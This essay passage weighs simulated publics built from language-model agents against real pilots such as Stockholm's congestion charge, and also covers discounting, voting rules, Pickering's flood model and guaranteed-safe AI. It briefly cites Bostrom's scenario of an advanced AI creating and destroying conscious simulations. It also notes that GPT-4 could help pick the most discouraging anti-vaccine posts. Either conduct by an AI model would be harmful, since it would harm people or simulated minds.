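Showing the other users' posts chronologically instead of by popularity spread attention much more evenly, reducing the most popular user's average follower count from 203 to 56, but it gave strong partisans an even greater advantage. Favouring posts that scored highly for empathy and reasoning weakened that advantage and raised the share of follows between groups from about 8% to 13%, but it concentrated attention on a few high-scoring posts. Reducing the visibility of popular posts made attention somewhat more equal.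 The remaining changes, showing more posts from the other side and hiding popularity counts or biographies, made little difference to any of the three problems.

Rittel thought planners could not have this kind of practice run. Larooij and Törnberg tested six reforms, restarting the simulated society five times for each, and found side effects that harmed no real users. They conclude that the problems may come from the basic design of social media, where reposts determine who gets noticed and so who gains followers, more than from the algorithms that select posts.

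The trial supports only part of that conclusion. Separation persisted without the popularity ranking, but attention became far more equal, so the ranking evidently contributed to the inequality. Larooij and Törnberg also treat their results as upper limits on what real reforms could achieve, because they tested extreme versions. That holds only if real users would respond no more strongly than the simulated ones, which nobody has shown. The trial also could not show whether people would enjoy the reformed platform or leave it. Larooij and Törnberg call their findings a starting point for further inquiry.

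Researchers can test some of these reforms on real people through browser extensions or with a platform's cooperation, but both methods are expensive, and platforms increasingly restrict access. *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026) therefore compares several reforms on simulated users before any human test.

### Obstacles for policy

A language model that "predicts" an old experiment may have been trained on the result. Vivalt's models did recognise some results from papers she had excluded because their findings were already public. Memory doesn't explain all of the success, since her main forecasts concerned later papers, and Ashokkumar and colleagues also found high correlations for studies that could not have been in GPT-4's training data. But past policies are still poor tests, because a model asked to simulate the public's response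 to the pandemic of 2020, for example, has already been trained on accounts of what happened.

Simulated people also tend to be too alike. Park and colleagues' simulations had 70% of the real spread in survey answers when given only demographic details, and 87% when given interviews and questionnaires. This matters whenever a policy depends on people at the extremes. Suppose a city plans to charge drivers £10 to enter the centre, and the most they would pay follows a bell curve with an average of £7 and a standard deviation of £3. About 16% of them would pay the charge. A simulation with the right average but 70% of the spread would put this at 8%, so the city would expect about half the revenue it would actually get.

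*The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) reports that, in a study in Singapore, simulated answers were more accurate for young, male, Chinese and Christian profiles, and much less accurate for Malay respondents aged 35 to 44. Planners who relied on a simulated public would therefore get a less accurate picture of some residents' views than of others', and might not notice.

One remedy is to survey a small number of real people and use their answers to correct the simulation. If 41% of the simulated twins of 200 real residents support the charge but only 34% of the residents themselves do, the city can subtract seven points from the result for its ten thousand simulated residents. *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* (van Loon and Kanopka, 2026) works out when such methods make an experiment more precise and how to divide a budget between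 real and simulated participants. Because the real sample corrects for the model's bias, a poor simulation wastes money but does not make the result misleading.

That correction requires something to measure, and when a policy has no precedent, researchers can measure only people's opinions about it. Park and colleagues got their best survey results, 75.2%, by training a model on other participants' answers to the same questions. Nobody can collect equivalent answers about living beside a freeway that doesn't exist. Residents can say how they expect to react, but they may be wrong, and a perfect digital twin would reproduce their error.

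### Who uses simulated publics

Investors have fewer doubts than the researchers. Peng and colleagues note that Simile, a company based on Park's work, has raised $100 million, and that competitors are valued at around $1 billion. Customers for such services include market researchers and political campaigns. In *Here Come the Synthetic Voters*, Karpas (2026) and two researchers discussed when campaigns can use simulated evidence and how it may affect the relationship between politicians and public opinion. In Britain, the New Statesman (2026) called simulated respondents perhaps the most controversial use of AI in polling.

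Traditional survey companies are more cautious. Gallup is studying simulated responses but says it will never present them as human ones. It sees a use for them in refining hypotheses and testing questionnaires before real people answer. Gligorić makes a similar case in *Valid Survey Response Simulations*, since a four-week survey can cost $20,000 and a badly worded question wastes that money. The survey firm Verasight tried to replicate popular industry methods in four experiments, and Morris, Leff and Enns (2026) report in *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* that none of them could replace its respondents. Verian, another survey firm, argues that simulated answers have no reliable link to the real population. Both firms earn their money by surveying real people, but Peng and colleagues, who do not, also found simulated responses disappointing.

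Evidence about governments is thinner. eWEEK's *The Quiet Rise of Synthetic Public Opinion in Government* (2025) reports that public institutions increasingly use AI to predict reactions to policy, such as how rural voters would react to climate laws or neighbourhoods to new zoning rules. It is much harder to find a named government that has based a particular decision on such a forecast and published its checks of the forecast. Academic examples are easier to find. *Conditional Endorsement* (2026) used simulated adults with different skill levels to evaluate Canada's national AI strategy, and lists earlier simulations of a universal basic income and of campaigns against vaccine hesitancy.

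The checks that exist are mostly voluntary. Gallup promises disclosure, and *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) calls for audits of whether a result holds when the model or the instructions change. Accurate simulations could also be misused. Bickley points out that GPT-4 could help identify which posts would do most to discourage vaccination, even if it refused to write them. A government could likewise use a simulated public to find the most persuasive defence of a bad plan.

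### Could simulated people be harmed?

Peng and colleagues say one advantage of simulated people is that researchers can put them through harmful situations "without ethical risk". This assumes that simulated people can't suffer. If they could, the trial would have real consequences, and simulating a disastrous policy a thousand times would create a thousand sets of victims.

Many philosophers hold that a mind depends on how a system works rather than what it is made of. If they are right, a computer that reproduced a person's mental processes in enough detail would have experiences, and its distress at losing a home would be real. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom called the mistreatment of such beings "mind crime". He feared that a very advanced AI might create vast numbers of conscious simulations to learn about human psychology and then destroy them.

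Other philosophers think consciousness requires a living body, or at least something a computer program lacks. They point out that a simulated storm gets nobody wet. On this view, even a perfect simulation of grief would contain no grief, so planners could simulate any number of disasters without causing suffering in the simulation.

Whether language models can have experiences at all is disputed, but today's simulated publics give less cause for concern than Bostrom's example whichever side is right. Each of the 500 users on Larooij and Törnberg's platform was a short biography and a record of posts, from which the same language model produced the next action, so the users were not 500 separate minds. If the trial could harm anything, it would presumably be the language model, and it is hard to see why playing a resident who has lost a home would be worse for it than writing a sad story.

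The concern would grow if modellers tried to fix the errors in simulated behaviour by reproducing how people think and feel. Planners may not need that. When Park and colleagues deleted 80% of each interview, the accuracy of their simulations fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. A traffic model can include the time the nurse leaves for work without representing how she feels about it.

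## Who decides whether a simulated outcome is good?

Even if a city could simulate a new freeway perfectly, residents and commuters would still disagree about whether to build it. Rittel held that everybody affected by a plan is entitled to judge it, and that nobody's judgement is superior to anybody else's.

Planners often get around this by choosing a measure of performance, such as total travel time or benefits minus costs, and looking for the plan that scores best. Rittel and Webber called constructing that measure and choosing which solutions to consider "the wicked part of the problem". Finding the best-scoring plan afterwards is a tame problem that a computer can help with.

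### Weighing the future

Suppose the simulation shows that a plan will bring a benefit of 10 after one year and a loss of 40 after thirty. Economists usually compare sums at different dates by discounting, which means dividing a sum that is $t$ years away by $(1+r)^t$, where $r$ is the annual discount rate. The plan's present value is then

$$\frac{10}{1+r}-\frac{40}{(1+r)^{30}}.$$

At a rate of 3%, this is 9.71 − 16.48, a loss of about 6.8. At 7% it is 9.35 − 5.25, a gain of about 4.1. The verdict reverses at a rate of about 4.9%. People who favour a high rate may point out that money invested today will grow. Others may reply that an injury in thirty years will hurt as much as one today. A better simulation can't settle this disagreement, because both sides already agree about the 10 and the 40.

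The verdict also depends on when the simulation stops. A twenty-year run would show only the benefit. A sixty-year run might show a gain of 50 in the final year, which, discounted at 3% a year, is worth about 8.5 today and would make the plan worthwhile again. Since the effects of a wicked problem's solution have no natural end, someone has to choose when to stop.

The city could compromise on the discount rate. Suppose half the residents use 3% and half use 7%, and the council averages their valuations. If the later loss is 33 instead of 40, the average is about +0.6, so the council adopts the plan. But if it decides today whether to start the same plan in ten years, the average is about −0.2, so it refuses. The residents who use 7% give so little weight to distant events that those who use 3% largely determine the average. Ten years later, with the same residents and the same forecast,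 the council would approve the plan it had refused.

Other ways of averaging have similar problems. *On the time consistency of collective preferences* (2016) describes a result by Jackson and Yariv for groups whose members discount at different rates. If the group never rejects something that everybody prefers, its choices must either be inconsistent over time or follow one member's preferences. *Monotone additive statistics* (2021) shows that a group choosing between uncertain dates can avoid both problems, but only if it gives up the standard form of discounting.

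AI researchers face the same difficulty when they build a system to serve several people. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) proves a related impossibility and notes that researchers have often assumed, without justification, that everyone discounts the future at the same rate. An objectively correct rate would remove the problem, but using it would override people's stated preferences.

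### Limits that the public sets

In guaranteed-safe AI, somebody has to write the safety specification. Dalrymple and colleagues say it should encode society's criteria for acceptable risk, ideally chosen through collective deliberation.

One such criterion is a societal risk curve, which sets how often society will tolerate accidents of each size. ARIA noted in a 2024 call for proposals that the nuclear and aviation industries commonly use these curves. Suppose one design for a tunnel would kill one person every year, and another would kill 100 people once a century. Both average one death a year, but a curve can permit the first design and forbid the second, and the public would have to decide whether it should.

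Dalrymple and colleagues argue that written specifications make democratic oversight easier, because regulators and the public can read them and challenge the assumptions. That is an advantage over a planner's unstated preferences, but their paper is mainly technical and doesn't explain how to run the deliberation. Existing practice is far from their ideal. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) says that society has no accepted risk tolerance for AI, and *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) finds that AI companies have set their own thresholds ad hoc, with limited justification.

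ARIA set aside £3.4 million for research on this social side of its programme and lists six teams that it funds. In her 2026 thesis, Ammann proposes to develop two kinds of tools. Some would help people deliberate about acceptable risks and work out and explain what they want, including when their knowledge is tacit or spread among several groups. Others would be mathematical bargaining methods for combining people's preferences, even when those preferences are only partly known. She hopes the resulting specifications will be "defensibly close to what affected publics would endorse on reflection". The thesis presents these ideas as research questions, not as a finished method.

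A bargaining method has to include a view of what is fair. Suppose a city compares three plans by how much each group would gain over doing nothing.

| Plan | Residents' gain | Commuters' gain | Total | Product | Smaller gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New freeway | 1 | 12 | 13 | 12 | 1 |
| Wider existing road | 3 | 8 | 11 | 24 | 3 |
| More buses | 4 | 5 | 9 | 20 | 4 |

The freeway has the highest total. The wider road wins under a rule by the mathematician John Nash, which multiplies the gains. The buses do best for whichever group gains least. Under Nash's rule, a group can't change the ranking by multiplying all its figures by ten, but that advantage doesn't make the rule's choice the fairest. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) makes the general point that such rules encode different priorities, and that choosing one in high-stakes settings may require public participation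 or institutional backing.

In *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, part of an ARIA-funded project, Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026) consider which options a society should rule out before making a final choice. They give three reasons for withholding collective consent from an option: too few people accept it, it burdens a minority disproportionately, or a clearly better option exists.

To protect minorities, they give each group a veto in proportion to its size. A group $S$ out of $n$ people can block an option if none of them accepts it and all of them prefer more than a share

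$$1-\frac{|S|}{n}$$

of the options to it. If 25 of 100 residents live in the freeway's path, they can block an option when they all prefer more than 75% of the list to it. With ten options, they can therefore block the two they like least.

Dong and colleagues tested several rules on five sets of data. Simple majority approval failed to protect a minority in 37 of 60 cases about who should receive a donated kidney, and in 50 of 319 cases about AI answers to ethical questions. It had no such failures in nine political elections, but in all nine the veto alone let through a candidate whom fewer than half of the voters accepted. Dong and colleagues therefore recommend a version of the veto in which a group's power to block an option depends on how many people accept that option. Small groups keep roughly their proportional veto, and a majority can block any option.

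These rules assume that people report their preferences truthfully, but residents who want to stop a freeway may not. Planners can also manipulate the result by choosing which solutions to consider, even under a rule designed to protect minorities. Suppose the freeway is the residents' second-least-favourite of ten options. They prefer eight of the ten, or 80%, to the freeway, which is enough to block it. If the planners add one proposal that the residents like even less, the residents prefer only eight of eleven options to the freeway, or 73%, and can no longer block it.

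### A cap on one harm

A city might avoid much of this dispute by agreeing only on what must not happen. If it forbids any loss above 30 in a single year, it will reject the plan with the loss of 40 whatever the discount rate. Residents who want different cities may all accept such a cap without agreeing on how to weigh traffic against noise. Dalrymple and colleagues also want specifications that a system can satisfy completely, so that it has no reason to optimize further.

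But somebody still has to choose the cap of 30, which would also reject a plan with a gain of 1,000 and a loss of 31. The city also has to decide how long the cap applies, since the plan would pass a check covering only 25 years.

Even a cap on deaths could limit either the total or each person's risk. Suppose one road would cause an average of one death a year, with the risk spread evenly over a million people. Another would cause an average of half a death a year, with the risk spread evenly over the 500 people living beside it. A cap on total deaths favours the second road. But each of those 500 people would face an annual risk of one in 1,000, compared with one in a million for each person near the first road, so a cap on individual risk favours the first. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* cites Starr's observation that these two ways of valuing risk often conflict.

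Rittel thought every constraint was a decision, usually to resign oneself to something. His example is a company that delivers prefabricated building parts by truck and limits their height so they fit under the lowest underpass in the area. The company could instead pay to raise the underpass, or fly the parts over it by helicopter, so in accepting the limit it has decided that neither is worth the cost. Similarly, a city that caps pollution at today's level has decided not to pay for cleaner air.

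A cap therefore rules out some outcomes without settling which of the rest is best. This can be very useful when nearly everyone agrees about the harm and little is lost by avoiding it, as when a DNA synthesiser is programmed not to make known pathogens. But several freeway plans may satisfy a cap, and residents will disagree about them for the same reasons as before.

### Planning as argument

Rittel's alternative was to treat planning as an argument among the people affected. In his example, a company is deciding where to put a factory. Somebody may first object to building one at all. If the others still want it, they set out the arguments and evidence for and against each site, choose one, and then argue about whether the building should have one storey or two. A simulation could provide evidence at any of these stages, but it would not replace the argument.

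Rittel wanted to include everyone partly for their local knowledge, since he saw a "symmetry of ignorance" in which nobody knows better because of a degree or status. He also thought the verdict depends on who judges. He called a measurement objective if it doesn't matter who carries it out. A simulation can be objective in this sense even though a judgement about whether its results are good can't. Rittel thought people could instead explain the basis of their judgements to one another, which might raise doubts and show which disagreements mattered most.

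A scoring system doesn't avoid personal judgement. A planner who can't say offhand whether a plan is good may score its cost, safety and upkeep separately, and then divide cost into land, construction and roofing. The smallest parts still have to be judged offhand, so a more systematic planner has to make more of these judgements.

Rittel admitted that deliberation may bring understanding without agreement. He offered no rule for what to do in that case, which is a serious gap because a city must eventually decide whether to build the freeway. A voting rule could fill the gap, but the residents would have to agree on that rule too. Deliberation also favours people who are confident in public and have free evenings, which the nurse may not have.

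### The flood model in Pickering

In participatory modelling, the people affected by a problem help build and question the simulation. *Coproducing flood risk knowledge* (Landström, Whatmore and colleagues, 2011) describes a typical project in a Portuguese river basin. Fifty-seven representatives of local interests helped define the problem at the first workshop. Seventeen attended the second, which produced an outline of a model with 91 variables, and twenty discussed the model's results under different policies at the third. The researchers wrote the equations between workshops.

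Landström and colleagues went further in Pickering, a market town in North Yorkshire, where residents were in dispute with the authorities over flooding. British engineers normally estimate how likely various river flows are, where each would flood, and how much the damage would cost. They define risk as probability multiplied by consequences, and they require a flood defence's economic benefits to exceed its cost, a measure of success that was in place before anyone asked residents what they wanted.

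Eight residents, five researchers and a facilitator looked for an alternative to the government's engineering scheme, according to PreventionWeb's *Bridging the gap between flood science and communities*. The researchers found the residents through notices in places such as shop windows and the library. The residents took part as individuals, not as representatives of farmers or councils, so that they would be free to change their minds. The scientists agreed to let the discussions determine their methods, even if the group decided against modelling. The group eventually produced a new computer model. About 200 people came to see its work in October 2008 and could try the modelling themselves, according to the Ryedale Flood Research Group's *Ryedale Exhibition*.

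The district council later agreed to spend £800,000 on two embankments to hold back water. In a statement from the Ryedale Flood Research Group, Sarah Whatmore, one of the project's leaders, called this a wonderful and "all too rare" result. The government then funded a larger project from 2011 to 2015. Forest Research's *Slowing the Flow at Pickering* lists 167 leaky wooden dams, 187 heather-bale dams, 44 hectares of new woodland and a large flood storage area. The storage area was designed to hold 120,000 cubic metres, according to the Slowing the Flow Partnership's *Slowing the Flow at Pickering* (2014).

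Forest Research puts the town's annual chance of flooding at less than 4%, down from 25%. If years are independent, the chance of at least one flood in a decade has fallen from about 94% to at most 34%. After heavy rain at Christmas 2015, some people said the measures had saved the town, and others said the rain had been too light to test them. A later study concluded, with fairly high confidence, that the measures had reduced the peak flow by 15–20% and kept water out of a museum and a few homes. That conclusion rests on an estimate of what the river would have done without the measures. *Community action on natural flood management* (Garvey, 2021) cautions that the effectiveness of such natural methods is not fully established and depends on scale.

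The case shows that residents can help produce a model that leads to real changes. It is weaker evidence that they chose better than the engineers, since nobody built the original scheme for comparison. The eight volunteers who answered a notice may also differ from their neighbours. The people of Pickering presumably all wanted fewer floods in the town, whereas people arguing about a freeway may want opposite things.

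### Judging before and after

People may also judge an outcome differently once they have lived with it. Residents who dread the noise of a freeway may stop noticing it, while others who looked forward to a shorter commute may miss their old neighbours. A perfect simulation could predict these later opinions, but the city would still have to decide which ones should count.

Later opinions have the advantage of experience, but they may come from different people. Suppose 600 of 1,000 residents oppose a freeway and the other 400 approve of it. After it opens, 300 opponents move away and 300 supporters move in. Approval rises from 40% to 70%, although nobody has changed their mind. Those who stay may also have got used to a road that still harms them. If later approval were enough, planners could justify almost any plan that people would eventually tolerate.

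Ammann's standard of what people "would endorse on reflection" doesn't specify whether they reflect before or after the freeway opens. Dalrymple and colleagues mention defining harm by how a group of wise people would judge an outcome, but someone would have to choose those people and guess their verdict. A city could at least show residents forecasts of opinion before and after the opening, with separate figures for people who would stay, move away and move in. Residents could then debate how much weight to give people who don't live there yet, while they can still reject the freeway.

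## When is a small real trial better than a simulated one?

Instead of forecasting what residents will think of a plan, a city can sometimes let them live with it for a few months and then ask. For seven months in 2006, Stockholm charged drivers to enter the city centre, then switched the charge off and held a vote on bringing it back. If planners can try out many policies this way, fewer policies are one-shot operations than Rittel thought. But a real trial usually costs more than a simulated one, harms people if the plan is bad, and can give the wrong answer.

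### The case for trial and error

McCall and Burge (2016) argue in *Untangling Wicked Problems* that whether planners get only one attempt depends on the scale and cost of the project. A city can't try out a freeway, but it can close a street to cars for a weekend and reopen it on Monday. Rittel and Webber would probably have agreed about the street, so the disagreement is over how many public policies can't be tried out first, like the freeway.

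In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), Karl Popper recommended "piecemeal social engineering" over attempts to rebuild a whole society from a blueprint. He counted a new kind of tax or a penal reform as a social experiment. A small reform does limited damage if it goes wrong. It is also easier to learn from, because people who change everything at once can't tell which change had which effect.

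In *Reforms as Experiments*, Campbell (1969) explained why governments rarely learn even from small reforms. Politicians promise that a reform will work, so it is politically risky for them to find out that it doesn't. He suggested that they commit to solving a problem instead. They would try Policy A for five years and, if nothing had improved, switch to Policy B. Officials could then allow an honest evaluation, because they would not lose their jobs if Policy A failed. AcaWiki's *The Experimenting Society* summarises a later essay in which Campbell imagined a whole society run this way.

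He also warned that people can draw the wrong lesson from a trial. In 1955, after a record number of traffic deaths, Connecticut began a severe crackdown on speeding. Deaths fell from 324 to 284, and the governor announced that the programme had saved 40 lives. But deaths had gone up and down before, and they usually fall in the year after a record whatever anyone does. Campbell thought the crackdown had done some good, partly because deaths did not rise in any of the next few years, but the single drop didn't show how much. Where possible, he wanted governments to assign a policy at random and keep a comparison group. Otherwise, he thought they should check rival explanations, such as dry weather or sales of seat belts.

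In *You can't brute force the unsolvable*, a post in his newsletter One Useful Thing, the management professor Ethan Mollick argues that the one-shot claim may have been true in 1973 but is often wrong now, because people have much better tools for quick, cheap experiments. His example is One Laptop per Child, a programme launched in 2005 to give very cheap laptops to the world's poorest children, which never achieved its goals. Its designers could have tested early versions of the software on ordinary laptops before committing major resources. Mollick adds that most interventions don't do much, so experiments are less risky than Rittel and Webber implied.

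That last point also makes small experiments less informative. Under the usual statistical conventions, a trial that compares two equal groups needs roughly

$$\frac{16}{d^2}$$

people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of $d$ standard deviations. An effect of 0.5 requires 64 people per group, but an effect of 0.1 requires 1,600. A popular website can find 3,200 visitors in an hour, whereas a small town might have to enrol every schoolchild. Mollick's observation is also about typical interventions, and gives little comfort to a family whose house is in the way of a freeway.

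### Small steps that succeed

Rittel and Webber had a different objection to proceeding by small steps. They thought every wicked problem could be a symptom of a higher-level problem, as street crime may be a symptom of poverty. If planners work at too low a level, they may succeed there and make the higher-level problem harder to solve. In their example, an office computerises its procedures. The work becomes cheaper and easier, but the office becomes harder to reorganise, because changing the system is expensive and the people who control the information may resist losing their power.

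Campbell's method doesn't deal with this, because his officials move on to Policy B only when Policy A fails. An office that measured its costs before and after computerising would conclude that the trial had succeeded. Doing nothing can entrench a problem too, and planners who insist on working at the highest level may never start. But the objection does mean that planners learn from a successful trial only about the question they asked.

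### The Stockholm trial

Before the 2002 election, Stockholm's mayor promised no road tolls in the next term. Her party, the Social Democrats, then needed the Green party's support to govern Sweden, and the Greens demanded a full-scale trial of congestion charging. *The Stockholm congestion charges* (Eliasson, 2014) describes the furious debate that followed. Opponents called for a referendum, which they expected to win, but the politicians scheduled it for after the trial.

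The city put 18 charging points around its centre. On weekdays, drivers paid the equivalent of €1 to €2, depending on the hour, each time they passed one in either direction, up to €6 a day. Officials wanted to cut traffic into and out of the centre by 10–15%. The planners' transport model predicted a larger fall, which seemed unreasonable even to the modellers.

| | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
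| Traffic across the boundary, peak hours | −17% | −19% |
| Traffic across the boundary, all charged hours | −16% | −20% |
| Public transport passengers | +6% | +4% to +5% |

*Accuracy of congestion pricing forecasts* (Eliasson, Börjesson and colleagues, 2013) judged that the model had predicted what mattered most to planners well enough to be useful. The model was also much better than drivers at predicting what drivers would do. Drivers' survey answers about how they would change their travel, or had changed it, implied a fall of 5–10% in private trips, but the real fall was around 30%. Drivers had not noticed about three-quarters of their own response, so digital twins that matched their survey answers would have underestimated the fall by just as much.

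But the model could not predict travel times accurately. It underestimated the reduction in delays inside the boundary by 34%, and its forecasts for roads outside were completely wrong. When a junction at the edge of the centre is full, the queue can stretch back and block junctions miles away. The model could not represent such queues, so it could not show them disappearing. The planners knew about this structural error and aimed to relieve the worst bottlenecks instead of relying on predicted travel times.

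The charge began on January 3, 2006, and traffic fell that day. Traffic rose nearly to its old level when the trial ended on July 31, and fell again when the charge returned in August 2007. This pattern is much stronger evidence than Connecticut's single drop, because an unrelated cause would have had to come and go on the same dates. The trial also included extra bus services, but Eliasson attributes at most 0.1% of the reduction to them. While the charge was off, traffic stayed 5–10% below its 2005 level, perhaps because some drivers had formed new habits. However, roadworks and faulty equipment made the counts from that year less reliable.

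Public opinion changed too. In the spring of 2004, 43% of residents said they would vote for a permanent charge. Support fell to 34% just before the trial and rose to 53% once it had begun. In the September referendum, 53% of valid votes were in favour. Support reached 65% by the end of 2007 and 72% in 2013. Transport & Environment's *Stockholm votes ‘yes’ to congestion charging* contrasts this with Edinburgh, whose residents clearly rejected a proposed charge before trying it. Stockholm would probably have rejected its charge as well if it had voted in late 2005.

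Researchers disagree about why public support changed. In *The Stockholm congestion – charging trial 2006*, Eliasson, Hultkrantz and colleagues (2009) consider the visible improvement in travel times pivotal. According to *The Stockholm congestion pricing syndrome* (2014), however, self-interest and belief that the charge worked can explain only a minor part of the change. Support fell and recovered among people without cars just as it did among drivers who often paid. Eliasson suggests that people tend to resist a change and then get used to it. If so, the traffic counts are stronger evidence that the charge was good than the later approval is.

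Even this trial had consequences that were hard to reverse. After the referendum, the new national government kept the charge as part of a transport package worth around €10 billion and set aside the revenue for a bypass around the city. That made the charge more popular with politicians, and perhaps with drivers. But it also meant that a reversible measure to reduce traffic helped pay for a permanent road, the kind of outcome Rittel and Webber's objection gives us reason to look for.

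### Pilots that mislead

Stockholm tried its congestion charge on the whole city, so nobody had to guess how a small version would scale up. Most pilots cover only some of the people a policy would eventually reach, and the people left out can affect the result.

In *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?*, Crépon, Duflo and colleagues (2013) tested whether a French programme that helped unemployed young graduates look for work did so at the expense of other job seekers. They randomly assigned 235 local areas to offer the help to none, a quarter, half, three-quarters or all of the eligible job seekers, and then chose the individuals at random. After eight months, those offered help were more likely to have a stable job, but part of their gain came at the expense of eligible job seekers who had not been offered it, especially where jobs were scarce. The gains were also temporary,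 and the programme seems to have had very little net benefit.

An ordinary pilot would miss the jobs that people in a programme take from other job seekers. Suppose that an area has 100 job seekers, 40 of whom would find jobs without any programme. The programme helps 50 of the 100, chosen at random, and 25 of them find jobs, compared with 16 of the other 50. The comparison suggests nine extra jobs, but only one more person is in work than there would have been without the programme. Crépon and colleagues could detect the losses among people who weren't helped because some of their areas had no programme at all. Assigning whole communities to get a programme or go without, as Mexico did with its school payments, can help for the same reason.

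A programme may also become less effective because different people run it. *Experimental Evidence on Scaling Up Education Reforms in Kenya* (Bold, Kimenyi and colleagues, 2018) compared schools that received an extra teacher on a fixed-term contract. When an international charity ran the scheme, pupils' test scores rose significantly. When the Kenyan government offered teachers identical contracts, scores did not rise. Bold and colleagues attribute the difference to delays and political opposition, including the way teachers interpreted the contracts. Campbell had warned in 1969 that a repeated treatment may lack the component that made the original work.

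Expanding a program can also use up whatever made the pilot succeed. After small classes did well in a Tennessee experiment, California reduced class sizes across the state and suddenly needed thousands of new teachers. Jepsen and Rivkin (2009) found in *Class Size Reduction and Student Achievement* that smaller classes raised achievement, but that the influx of inexperienced and uncertified teachers offset part of the gain. A simulation could have predicted the shortage if it had included the supply of teachers.

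One remedy is a larger trial. *The Politics and Practice of Social Experiments*, a history of American welfare research, describes how randomised trials grew from pilots with several hundred people to evaluations of statewide programmes with tens of thousands. Larger trials show more of what happens at full scale, but they also expose more people to harm if the policy is bad.

A trial's time limit can also cause errors. As Lucas's argument suggests, people may respond less to a seven-month charge than to a permanent one. The Stockholm trial, which ended in July 2006, was also too short to reveal all the later effects. Drivers' measured sensitivity to the charge rose by about a fifth between 2006 and 2009. The city had exempted cars that could run on alternative fuels, and their market share grew from 3% to 15% over the same period. Critics began to question the exemption's environmental benefit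 because it covered cars that could burn ethanol even if their owners filled them with petrol. Sweden abolished the exemption in 2012.

### What waiting is worth

Two papers from 1974 explain why a trial can be worth running even when the plan already looks good. Arrow and Fisher, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to develop a piece of wild land. An owner who waits can still leave the land wild if it turns out to be more valuable that way, but an owner who has already developed it can't undo the decision. Claude Henry independently reached a similar result in *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty*, and showed that planners who treat the average forecast as certain will choose irreversible projects too often. Option value is the gain from keeping the choice open until more is known, and it exists even for someone who isn't averse to risk.

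Suppose that a project costs 100 and will turn out to be worth either 180 or 40, with equal odds. Building it now gains, on average,

$$\tfrac12(180-100)+\tfrac12(40-100)=10.$$

A planner who looked no further would build. But suppose that a reversible pilot costs 10 in total and always reveals which case is true. The planner then builds only in the good case, and the average gain is

$$\tfrac12(180-100)+\tfrac12(0)-10=30.$$

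The pilot is therefore worth 20 more than building at once. This advantage would disappear if the delay caused losses of more than 20, as it might in an epidemic.

Now suppose that a simulation costs only 1 and identifies the true case with probability $q$, whichever case it is. A planner who follows its advice gains, on average,

$$\tfrac12\bigl[80q-60(1-q)\bigr]-1=70q-31.$$

This exceeds the pilot's 30 only if $q$ is above 61/70, or about 87%. If $q$ is below about 59%, the planner would do better to ignore the simulation and build. Between those figures, the simulation is useful, but the pilot is better.

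The comparison so far assumes that the pilot is never wrong, which is too generous. If the pilot is right with probability $p$, its average gain is $70p-40$, and the simulation has the higher average gain whenever its accuracy $q$ is more than $p-9/70$. Because the simulation costs 9 less, it can be about 13 percentage points less accurate than the pilot and still do as well. If displacement and scaling problems reduce the pilot's accuracy to 80%, a simulation needs only about 67%. A pilot that is right less than about 71% of the time is worse than building straight away.

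$q$ is hard to estimate because a planner has to compare the simulation's answers with real outcomes to learn how often they are right. Rerunning the simulation only tests whether its answers are consistent. To be 95% confident that its accuracy is above 87%, a planner would need its answers to be correct for 22 out of 22 similar projects. A new kind of policy has no such record, and building one means carrying out real projects, including some that did badly in the simulation.

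### Simulate, try, correct

A planner with many possible designs can use both methods. At the prices above, piloting 20 designs would cost 200, whereas simulating all of them and piloting the best would cost 30. Stockholm's planners used their model this way. They found it easy to design a charge that merely moved congestion around, and they discarded several proposals after the model showed they would not work. Eliasson thinks the model's greatest value may have been the coherence of its results, which often surprised the planners at first but were easy to explain afterwards. As in robust decision making, a planner can also use the models to find which uncertain fact matters most, and then design the pilot to measure it.

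The real trial can improve the next simulation. The Swedish city of Gothenburg introduced a similar charge in 2013. Its drivers had many more ways around the charging points, so the forecast depended heavily on how much they would pay to save time. If the charge is €1.50 and avoiding it takes ten minutes longer over the same distance, a driver should pay if they value an hour at more than €9. Surveys put the median commuter's value at €5 an hour, which implied that most drivers would take detours.

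The modellers doubted this, partly because of what had happened in Stockholm. West, Börjesson and Engelson explain in *Forecasting effects of congestion charges* (2016) that a further survey about routes led them to raise the median to €10.80. The forecast was then that peak traffic would fall by 11%, and it fell by 12%. Average travel times on selected roads fell by 14.6%, against a predicted 14.0%. The forecast was less accurate outside peak hours, when traffic fell by 10% rather than the predicted 7%.

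These figures somewhat overstate the model's accuracy. Drivers who passed several charging points within an hour paid only once, and the model predicted that this rule would make about 30% of passages free. In fact 45% were free, mainly because the model had not allowed for people who drove in and out again within the hour. West and colleagues corrected the average charge after seeing the results, and tested a version of the model with land use and roads updated to 2013. A planner in 2012 could not have made either change with the same confidence, but planners can use the correction in the next city.

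Cities that learn from another city's trial should be careful about which lessons they carry over. Börjesson and Kristoffersson (2014) found that drivers in Stockholm and Gothenburg adapted to congestion charges in many of the same ways, even though far more commuters used public transport in Stockholm. But the cities differed in how accurate the forecasts were and in how the public received the charge. A trial in one city can improve another city's traffic model, but it may not show how that city's residents will vote.

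### Guarantees that expire

Stockholm's trial worked much like the limited approval periods proposed for guaranteed-safe AI. The charge ended automatically on a fixed date, the city could return to untolled streets as a safe state, and the charge could resume only after the public had judged the evidence. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that a shorter period also makes verification easier, since there are fewer steps to check.

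Dividing a plan into short periods does not by itself make it safer. If a world model has a 1% chance of being wrong at each step, a guarantee for ten steps holds with a probability of at least 90%. Over ten such periods in a row, the probability falls to 37%, the same as for a single period of 100 steps. Any improvement has to come from what people do between periods. If they used each period's results to halve the risk of error in the next, the probability for all 100 steps would be about 82%. They may also be able to stop after a small failure, before it becomes a large one.

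Monitoring also helps only if there is a safe fallback. In the self-driving car that Dalrymple and colleagues use as an example, the backup system has to meet fewer requirements and relies on weaker assumptions about the surroundings, so it can remain safe in conditions the main system was not designed for. A city could similarly state in advance that it will suspend a charge if traffic on the surrounding roads rises by more than 5%. That rule requires much less knowledge of drivers than a forecast does.

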